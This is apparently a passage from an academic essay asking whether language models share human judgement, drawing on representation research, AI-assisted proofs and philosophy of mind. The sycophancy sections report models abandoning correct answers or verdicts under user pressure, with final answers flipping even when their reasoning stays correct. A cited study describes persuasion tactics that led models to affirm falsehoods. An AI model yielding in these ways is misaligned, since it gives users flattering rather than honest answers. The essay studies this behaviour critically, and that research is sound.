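One such argument starts from the training target. A story might read, "Ana had €40 in a tin. She took out €15 on Monday and put back €8 on Thursday, so the tin now held €". The next number is 33. Training penalises a network by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A network that has learned only that some amount of money belongs here might give each of 50 amounts a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 5.6 bits. A network that keeps track of the money in the tin might give 33 a probability of 90%, for a penalty of 0.15 bits. There are far too many stories of this kind to memorise, so adjusting the network to reduce the penalty should push it towards keeping track.

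The same reasoning applies to who knows a secret, where the keys are or why a bridge collapsed, and also to the people who write the text. To predict a conspiracy theorist's next sentence, it helps to represent what conspiracy theorists believe, true or not. Models therefore predict text better if they represent how people judge things as well as how the world works, which could be part of the reason their judgements resemble ours.

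But a pressure towards learning something doesn't guarantee that the network will learn it. Most tokens are easy to predict without any such picture, and a simple rule that works on 95% of stories may remove most of the penalty. *General agents need world models* proves a stronger result for a different kind of system, agents that act to reach goals. Any agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be extracted from the agent's choices. The more complex the goals it achieves, the more accurate the model has to be. But the environment of a network trained only to predict text is text, and it is a further step to say that a good model of text must be a model of what the text describes. Researchers have looked for such models directly, for instance in networks trained on the moves of board games.

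### Whether different networks form the same picture

If a network has to represent the world to predict well, then networks trained on different records of the same world should develop similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, text and images are shadows of the same world, and larger models trained on more varied tasks recover more of that world. The researchers suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, bigger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions.

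They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur close together and things that don't. In such a network, the similarity between the representations of a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together. The quantity is high when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event in the world had exactly one description and exactly one picture, these probabilities would be the same for words as for images, and both networks would arrive at the same similarities. Colours come surprisingly close to this. Huh and colleagues found roughly the same arrangement of colours in language models, in counts of which colours appear together in images, and in human colour perception. But they admit that the one-to-one condition fails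 in general. No description conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Networks represent each item as a list of numbers, and one can't compare the lists directly because the numbers mean different things in different networks. One can compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each. The score is

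shared neighbours / 10

averaged over all the items. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Better language models, from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, scored higher with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. On average, then, fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

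Later researchers have mostly narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times to find a score that shuffled data rarely exceeded, then used it to correct the observed scores, much as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The correction mattered most for linear CKA, a popular measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how close.

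You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this contrast mixes up two things. They linked all the items in each network into a tree, using the shortest links that connect them all, and counted the links two networks shared. By this measure, the networks' overall layouts also became increasingly similar. The similarity weakened only when the links had to be of similar length.

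The most damaging result for the hypothesis is that vision and language models agree much less when the collection of items is larger. Among only 1,024 pictures, there may be no other cars to match a photo of a car, so its nearest neighbours in both networks are the same vaguely related items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two models now rarely had the same neighbours. The nearest item in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed much more alike under the same test, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Longer captions raised agreement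 only up to 100 to 250 words. When the nearest 1% of items counted as neighbours, agreement held steady, which suggests that the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Recent language models have not kept getting closer to vision models as their scores on reasoning tests have risen.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that they converge in how they process their input but not in how they reason about it. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively, so some of the similarity must come from their shared design. But these scores use CKA, which Gröger and colleagues found can be high for unrelated networks, so they are weak evidence that training makes models less alike.

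Researchers disagree about what the remaining similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but says there is no consensus about what the networks converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal patterns don't represent anything by themselves, and that one also has to show how the system uses them. For judgements such as whether a news site is reliable, it matters as much that the similarity is coarse. A network can group newspapers with newspapers and cars with cars, as we do, and still distinguish between newspapers differently.

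### Proofs of open problems

In February 2026, the mathematical evidence for Chen and colleagues' view was modest. Models had solved some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that being on Erdős's list doesn't make a problem deep, and cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these results mostly came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques. This was a fair description at the time. A paper quoted at Leiter Reports listed four problems whose AI-assisted solutions had seemed new but were already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 article had settled another.

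Later results are harder to dismiss. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). The problem was one of Erdős's best known, so it had not stayed open for lack of attention.

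By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For F it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes F. The conjecture said that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original. A counterexample is a map with a nonzero constant determinant that no polynomial map can undo, for example because it sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Tao noted that the new counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

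A formula that only looked like a counterexample would have failed that check. A proof that only looked right would likewise fail in Lean, a language whose checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In November, a research system running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. Lean's check doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof sounds, so plausible wording can't be what makes this one correct.

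The checker removes errors by rejecting bad proofs, but that doesn't explain why the model's attempts included a correct one. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step offers ten reasonable-looking options, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible attempts, and something has to guide the model towards the few that work. A defender of the wording view could call this guide a sense of what is plausible, but it would have to be a sense of what is plausible in mathematics, which is much closer to understanding than the critics imply.

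The model may not have found the proof as a mathematician would. Chess programs find winning moves that no grandmaster sees, partly by examining millions of positions, which no grandmaster can do. Experts can follow the finished proof, but any proof has to be written in steps that others can check, so this doesn't show how the model found it. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because in post-training developers can reward a model whenever a checker confirms its answer. This trains the model to get the mathematics right, regardless of what people usually write. Nobody has a checker for whether a news site is reliable or an act was wrong, so the reward for those judgements usually has to come from people's own verdicts.

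## What it takes to judge: interpretation, reasons and responsibility

Critics and defenders of language models mostly argue about what goes on inside the network, but some philosophers think this can settle only part of the question. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to behave in ways the belief explains. For followers of Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, judging is more like making a promise, which nobody could find by scanning the person who made it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the dispute to deep disagreements of this kind about language and cognition. Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the framework one adopts determines whether a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything.

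### Belief as what explains behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move by asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do, which is far easier than working from its circuits or program. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. He held that if it reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had made a similar proposal in 1979, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies to language models. McCarthy thought that attributing beliefs to machines was most useful when their workings were opaque. He considered it legitimate for a thermostat too, but of little use because we already understand how thermostats work.

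Donald Davidson began with someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes David Lewis's version of the problem, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. If Karl says the same words whenever it rains, he may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that the sun is shining and be wrong every time. To get started, the interpreter has to assume that Karl is right about most things, which Davidson called the principle of charity.

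Under the principle of charity, we can credit a model with views about news sites only if it broadly agrees with us about them. If it disagreed with us about nearly every site, we would have no grounds for thinking that its word "unreliable" meant unreliable. The informative cases are therefore the ones where something changes. If we say that a model distrusts a site because the site hides its owner, we should expect it to judge the site less harshly once the owner is named, and to warn anyone who plans to cite the site before then. On this account, a person and a model share a judgement when the same beliefs and aims predict what both will do across many such changes. Current assistants meet this standard in part, since people successfully predict their behaviour this way every day.

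The failures are hard to interpret because behaviour depends on both beliefs and aims. A model that drops a correct answer when a user objects may have stopped believing it, or may be trying to please the user.

Davidson later added a requirement he called triangulation. A child says "dog", an adult looks at the same animal and corrects or confirms the word, and their shared reactions settle that the word is about the dog and not about something else, such as the child's visual image. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, Davidson doubted that typed answers alone could show whether a machine meant anything. A chatbot that exchanges only text with a user has no object in view that they can both react to. A model that receives images from a phone's camera while the owner corrects it comes closer to meeting the requirement.

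### A table with all the right answers

In 1981, Ned Block published the best-known objection to accounts of this kind, using a look-up table like Maudlin's. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. A machine finds the conversation so far in the list and types the next line. We could use the intentional stance to predict this machine as well as we predict a person, even though it only looks up its replies. If it has no beliefs, having beliefs must take more than being predictable in this way.

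One response is to accept that Block's table thinks. Pelczar seems committed to this in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, where he argues that an input-output architecture like a human brain's is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. Most philosophers would take that implication as a reason to reject his premise. Dennett pointed out instead that nobody could build the table, but Block's point was about what belief is.

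A better reply is that the right answers came from the programmers, who had to work out what a sensible person would say next in every conversation on the list. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the machine does detect real beliefs, but they are the programmers' beliefs, which the table stores as a letter stores its writer's. The machine cannot reply after the first hour of conversation, because nobody wrote entries beyond that point.

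This reply also helps the critics, because the text that trained a language model had human authors too. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* uses the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that models only pass on human writing, as a printing press does. It defends the view against the objection that models write new sentences, since a new sentence can inherit its meaning from old ones. The view has more trouble explaining names that a model coins and goes on using for things nobody has named before, because no earlier author can have given those names their reference. Their reference is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions of its own.

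### Taking ChatGPT at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think the case for AI minds is much simpler than all this. They start from what anyone can observe. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers it. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and is told that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and updates its answer. They then add connections that we rely on with people. Whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whoever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they set consciousness aside.

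They regard behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, so Block's table is not a counterexample to their view. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that an innocent man could be found that way doesn't clear him. A critic would have to identify what the table lacks and then show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

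The argument's weakest part is its starting observation. Cappelen and Dever estimate that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy, and ask how often any of us has mistaken a refrigerator for a thinker. But this record comes from our experience with people, animals and appliances, where things that seem to have minds nearly always do. It tells us little about a machine that developers trained to write what people write. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this worry and reply that our detection doesn't seem to depend on outward form, since readers attribute minds to fictional creatures quite unlike us. But in fiction, the author has already decided that the creature has a mind.

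Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more modest view. They would credit models with beliefs by default, unless something defeats that attribution, but they are more cautious about attributing demanding states such as conscious experience. They also ask when a failure is enough to defeat an attribution. Models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, without noticing that the ark was Noah's. But if a student does well on one tutor's tests and no better than chance on everyone else's, that does count against understanding, because understanding would have carried over to the other tests.

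On either of these accounts, a person and a model share a judgement if both believe that a site is unreliable. Current AI systems could meet that standard, but the person and the model could still have quite different reasons for the belief.

### Answering for a claim

Sellars wrote in 1956 that to call something knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Brandom illustrates the idea with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may pick out red things as reliably as we do, but it doesn't grasp that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green. Language models draw both conclusions easily. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) accordingly treats Brandom's theory, in which a word's meaning comes from its role in inference, as a good fit for them.

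But for Brandom, to assert a claim is also to commit oneself to it, which includes a responsibility to give reasons. A speaker with good enough reasons is entitled to the claim. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives Brandom's examples of both commitment and entitlement. Anyone committed to the claim that a figure is rectangular is also committed to the claim that it is polygonal. Anyone who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to say that a storm is probable, although a rising barometer may cancel the entitlement. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. A reviewer who calls a news site unreliable owes us her reasons, can't cite the site next week without explanation, and loses her entitlement if she turns out to have confused it with another site.

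In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) concludes that only people keep this score. A model's output may serve as a move in the game, but people decide whether the move is correct and bear the consequences. He calls the criterion positional, meaning that a judge must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction her. On this account, no behaviour could show that a model meets the criterion, however capable the model becomes. A Canadian tribunal took a similar line in 2024 when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the company's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

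People don't assign this position arbitrarily, which is a difficulty for this view. We begin to hold children to their word as they become able to give reasons and keep promises. If a model had every ability for which we grant people this position, we would need a further reason to deny it that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could grant it to AI systems. For now, a person and a model can't share a judgement in Brandom's sense, because they can't hold each other to it. Developers do penalise wrong answers in training, but this is more like adjusting a faulty thermostat than holding someone responsible.

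In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgement, which involves holding one's representations answerable to the world and caring whether they are right. A company's books can balance even when its warehouse is empty. A good auditor would check the warehouse and care what she found. Smith thought AI systems at the time could only reckon. Current agents can at least check outside evidence, for example by opening a news site, looking up its corrections and revising their rating. It is harder to say whether the result matters to them. A model that cared about the truth should at least be willing to tell users things they don't want to hear, and researchers can test that.

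### A verdict, a challenge and a retraction

In a test from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a user tells an assistant about baking cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Because of the allergy, the user put in peanuts instead of chocolate chips. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Suppose the model answers "wrong", the user replies that it was acceptable, and the model apologises and changes its verdict. The model has certainly produced new text, but what would make this a real retraction?

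The model's verdict would have to depend on reasons, and here the user has given none. If the user had explained that "nuts" was a slip and that the friend is allergic to chocolate, the model should have changed its verdict. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) makes the same distinction between pressure, which expresses disagreement without new information, and evidence, which adds new information. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measures the effect of pressure by fixing the model's first verdict and varying the user's reply. In one comparison, switching the side the user took shifted the probability of the second verdict by 0.42.

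Other results show how often models change their answers when challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and false counter-claims changed 15 to 34%. The reasoning model o3, from 2025, abandoned correct answers under false claims in 18% of trials. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports 32,270 challenges to newer models that answer questions about images. False assertions raised the rate of reversals by between 6 and 73 percentage points, depending on the model. However, resisting challenges is not enough to show judgement. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in least but also corrected itself least. Grok 4.6 was about as firm and corrected itself considerably more, which is closer to what we expect of someone who weighs what she hears.

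A real retraction should also come from the model's own assessment of the question. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) finds that strong reasoning models often fail to meet this condition, because their final answer flips even though their written reasoning stays correct through eight turns of pushback. We would say that a person who did this was giving in to keep the peace.

Yang and Jia (2025) studied unprompted retractions by small models from 2024 in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*. A model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, even though it gave her birthplace correctly when asked separately. The models retracted at most about a quarter of such errors. When the researchers shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern typical of wrong answers, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers. Shifting it the other way almost stopped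 the retractions. Retraction in these models therefore depended on an internal state related to whether the answer was right.

The last requirement concerns what speakers do after they make a judgement. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies Brandom's standard to an answer from Claude Sonnet and stresses that speakers are bound by how they repair or withdraw what they have said. A model can do much of this within a conversation. If the peanuts turn out to have been the safe choice, it can also withdraw its advice to warn the friend. But its corrections mostly don't carry over to other conversations. A model that concedes to one user that Evans wrote *The Varieties of Reference* may tell the next user that McDowell did, because the exchange doesn't change the network. Some assistants keep notes, but usually only for the same user. We would expect a person who had conceded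 the point to stop telling others that McDowell wrote the book. This is a limit of current products, not of machines as such, because developers could change it. Fenoglio would still say that a lasting correction isn't a withdrawn commitment unless others can hold the model to it.

### Agreement in judgements

Ludwig Wittgenstein, often cited for the view that meaning depends on shared practice, says in section 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that people who communicate must agree in their judgements as well as in their definitions. He compares this with measuring. We can describe how to use a ruler without reporting any results, but if careful people kept getting different lengths for the same table, there would be no such thing as measuring its length. Likewise, if competent readers never agreed on which news sites were reliable, defining "reliable" would not be enough to give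 the word a meaning.

So a model that uses "reliable" as we do has met a necessary condition for using our concept, but it doesn't follow that the model judges. A tape measure also gives constant results, but the carpenter does the measuring. In the preceding section, Wittgenstein says he means agreement in "form of life", the shared activities and reactions that give words their point, not agreement in opinions.

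Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein raises a puzzle about rules. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All his past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. His past answers can't settle which rule he was following. Fenoglio infers that correctness comes from a community's practice, and that a model isn't following our rule just because it matches our pattern. But the puzzle applies equally to an isolated person, so it can't separate people from models by itself. The difference would have to be in how each takes part in correcting others. Models already correct people's code and arithmetic, although Fenoglio would say that these corrections count only because people accept them.

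Wittgenstein also thought that some certainties, such as "I have hands", are like hinges on which the rest of our inquiry turns. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for something similar in eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They argued with the models about five claims, including 2 + 2 = 4 and the shape of the Earth, without offering evidence against the claims. In some conversations, they told a model that friends must trust each other, and it accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. In others, they got a model to admit that it had no real knowledge and then applied the admission to arithmetic. They found ways to make models reverse their position or suspend judgement on these claims, although some of the newer models held out longer. The results show that such conversations are possible, but don't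 measure how common they are. They are evidence that the models, unlike most people, don't hold these five claims as hinges. But a model that says "Barcelona" after an appeal to friendship may still represent Madrid as the capital.

### Knowing, and knowing why one can be trusted

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge adds an understanding of that competence and why it is reliable. An experienced editor may spot bad sources without being able to say how, while an equally skilled colleague also knows which signs she uses, why they work and where they mislead.

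Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that, on reliabilist views, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. By this standard, a model and an editor who both rate news sites well already share what matters. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard, reflective knowledge, which requires understanding the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluating the reliability of one's sources. Hila argues that models do neither and only pass on information whose basis people established in advance.

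The last part of Hila's claim is out of date, because an AI system has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which nobody had established before. In mathematics, a system can even give the right reason for trusting its result, which is that a proof checker accepted it. The evidence for reflection is weaker when models rate news sites. Steyvers and colleagues measured an internal signal of confidence, which is a start, but a model with Sosa's second grade of knowledge would also have to know why its way of rating sites works and when it would stop working.

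### Warrant in the whole practice

Cabitza and Colombo think it is a mistake to look for this knowledge in the model. A telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does, and a database doesn't have memories, yet both are indispensable to knowledge once people have procedures for checking and using what they produce. Cabitza and Colombo argue that relying on a model's verdict is likewise justified by the whole sequence from the user's prompt to the text, its interpretation and verification, its use, and someone's responsibility for the consequences. Checks by people are part of judging, as they are when people judge without a model, rather than compensation for a judgement the model failed to make. On this account, even a true answer can lack warrant, for instance if a disputed interpretation is presented as settled and its source is obscured.

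If this view is right, comparing a model's verdicts with a person's is rather like comparing an instrument with the person who uses it. A judgement is shared when people and software produce it together so that others can trace its sources, contest it and identify who is responsible for it. Current systems can already be part of such arrangements, for example when a clinician must approve each claim before it enters a patient's record.

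The account works best when people check everything. If an editor reviewed all 2,286 sites that Loru and colleagues gave their models, her review would supply the warrant, but the model would save her little work. If she checked 100 and accepted the model's verdicts on the other 2,186, her confidence in those verdicts would depend on whether the model handled those sites the same way as the ones she checked. That depends on what the model responds to, so we still need to know how it reaches its verdicts, even if the warrant comes from the practice.

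## What agreement by itself can show

Different processes can produce the same behaviour. The psychologist John Anderson made this point in 1976, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues take it from him and argue it with an example involving pigeons. It counts against the usual argument from agreement to shared judgement, which is that when a model and a person give the same verdicts on a long list of cases, the simplest explanation is that they reach them in the same way.

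*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives a cleaner example from computer science. Quicksort and Mergesort both put a list of numbers in order. Quicksort picks one number, puts the smaller ones before it and the larger ones after it, then does the same within each group. Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Both always return the same list, so nobody could tell from the results which one a computer was running.

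Quicksort and Mergesort both produce a sorted list, but other evidence can show which one a program uses. A simple version of Quicksort becomes very slow when the list is already in order, while Mergesort does not, and stopping the program halfway would also reveal the algorithm. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation, as the sorted list does here. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further and say that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether judgement lies behind it. That is too strong, because evidence can make an explanation more likely without proving it. How much more likely depends on how surprising the evidence would be if the explanation were false.

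Agreement between people and language models is often not very surprising. When two witnesses describe the same car, the match is much weaker evidence if one of them has read the other's statement. Models are trained on a vast number of human statements, including verdicts on news sites, well-known moral dilemmas and the results of published experiments. Both sides in the dispute therefore expect a model to agree with people on familiar items.

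### How much ten agreements are worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. In its odds form, it says:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | shared judge) / P(evidence | surface learner)

A "shared judge" here is a model that reaches verdicts much as people do, and a "surface learner" relies on wording. The fraction is the probability of the evidence if the model is a shared judge, divided by its probability if the model is a surface learner. The figures below are invented. Altered items are cases rewritten so that the usual wording no longer points to the right verdict.

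| | Familiar items | Altered items |
|---|---|---|
| A shared judge agrees with people on | 95% | 90% |
| A surface learner agrees with people on | 90% | 30% |
| One agreement multiplies the odds by | 1.06 | 3 |
| One disagreement multiplies the odds by | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Ten agreements multiply the odds by | 1.7 | 59,049 |

Someone who starts with odds of ten to one against a shared judge would still have odds of nearly six to one against after ten agreements on familiar items, but about 5,900 to one in favour after ten agreements on altered items. About 20 familiar agreements provide as much evidence as one altered agreement, and one familiar disagreement outweighs ten familiar agreements.

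Multiplying the factors assumes that once we know which kind of model we have, its answer to one item tells us nothing about its answer to the next. This is often false. If all ten altered items use the same trick, a surface learner that has a rule for that trick will pass all ten. In the extreme case, ten agreements count as one and the odds only triple. Altered items also become familiar to models once developers train on the published versions.

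The 30% figure is also weak because it depends on a guess about which cues a surface learner uses. A learner with better cues might agree with people on 80% of the altered items, and ten agreements would then multiply the odds by only about three. Critics who expect models to fail should therefore say in advance where they expect the failures to occur.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

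Two judges who are both right will agree however they got there, so errors are usually more informative. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge got each item right. If the judges' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which they are both right or both wrong will be

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose the first judge gets 90 of 100 items right and the second gets 80. They would match on 74 by chance. If all ten of the first judge's errors are among the second's 20, they match on 90, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.62. If they never miss the same item, they match on 70 and kappa is −0.15, even though their accuracies are the same as before.

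Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. A standard network and CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, each scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with each other. The researchers concluded that the networks very likely used a different strategy from people. They regard similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, as the sorting programs show. "Necessary" needs some care, because two people can do long division in the same way and slip on different sums. The 0.33 between people is therefore a better benchmark than a perfect score of 1.

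Newer networks have come closer. *LAION-C* (2025) reports scores of 0.15 to 0.45 with people for a range of vision models. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models 80 black silhouettes to identify. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people were with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its lead is uncertain because the test used so few pictures.

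Part of the gap may come from the measure. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people has to approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. If a person gets 80% right and a model 99%, kappa can't exceed 0.08, even if the person also makes every error the model makes. The limit is higher for weaker models, and one with 90% accuracy could reach 0.5 with a person who gets 75% right. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a proposal to rescale kappa between its limits for this reason. Without a correction of this kind, the measure is less informative about the best models, because they make few errors to compare.

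*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be.

A comparison can also look at the kinds of mistake each judge makes. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied errors on ARC, a set of puzzles in which one works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They had a language model try to edit a correct program for each puzzle so that it gave the same wrong answer as a person or a model. This worked for about half of the errors. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the odd one out red and the other shapes blue. Many people's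 answers fitted a program that coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which works for the first two examples but not the third.

The models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, made the same broad kinds of mistake as people. Their wrong rules were also too simple, often fitted only some of the examples, and most commonly relied on the wrong feature. But different puzzles were hard for people and for models. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models. Some of the similarity between models is unsurprising, because three of the four compared were GPT-OSS-120B with different amounts of reasoning. Even a detailed error can have more than one explanation, since LeGris and colleagues typically found two different programs for the same wrong answer.

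### The dispute over grammaticality

How much agreement researchers find also depends on how they ask. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and the early ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked this ten times about each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered yes to three-quarters of the questions and changed their answer from one repetition to the next about a fifth of the time. People given the same sentences were more accurate and more consistent.

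Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, since a speaker can follow a rule without knowing what "grammatically correct" means. For each sentence, they wrote another that differed only in the feature being tested, then checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. The GPT-3 models now scored at or near 100% on everything except sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. People did slightly worse than chance on those sentences.

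Hu and colleagues also noticed that people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the instructions that people had seen, the two GPT-3 models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. The answer key was also questionable, since it marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical although 43% of people accepted it.

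Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that Hu et al had applied different standards to people and models. People had judged each sentence on its own, without a matching sentence to compare it with. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other. They also suspected that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 might have seen the test sentences, which were online by then. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) continues the sceptics' case.

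The demand for a cut-off is mistaken. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sentence's probability depends both on how often people want to express its message and on whether it is grammatical. Suppose people express one thought a million times as often as another, and make a particular grammatical mistake once in a thousand sentences. The ungrammatical version of the common thought will then be about a thousand times as frequent as the correct version of the rare one. A model that predicts text well should reproduce this, so the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap. Comparing a grammatical sentence with its ungrammatical twin keeps the message nearly constant. The researchers tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and its predictions held.

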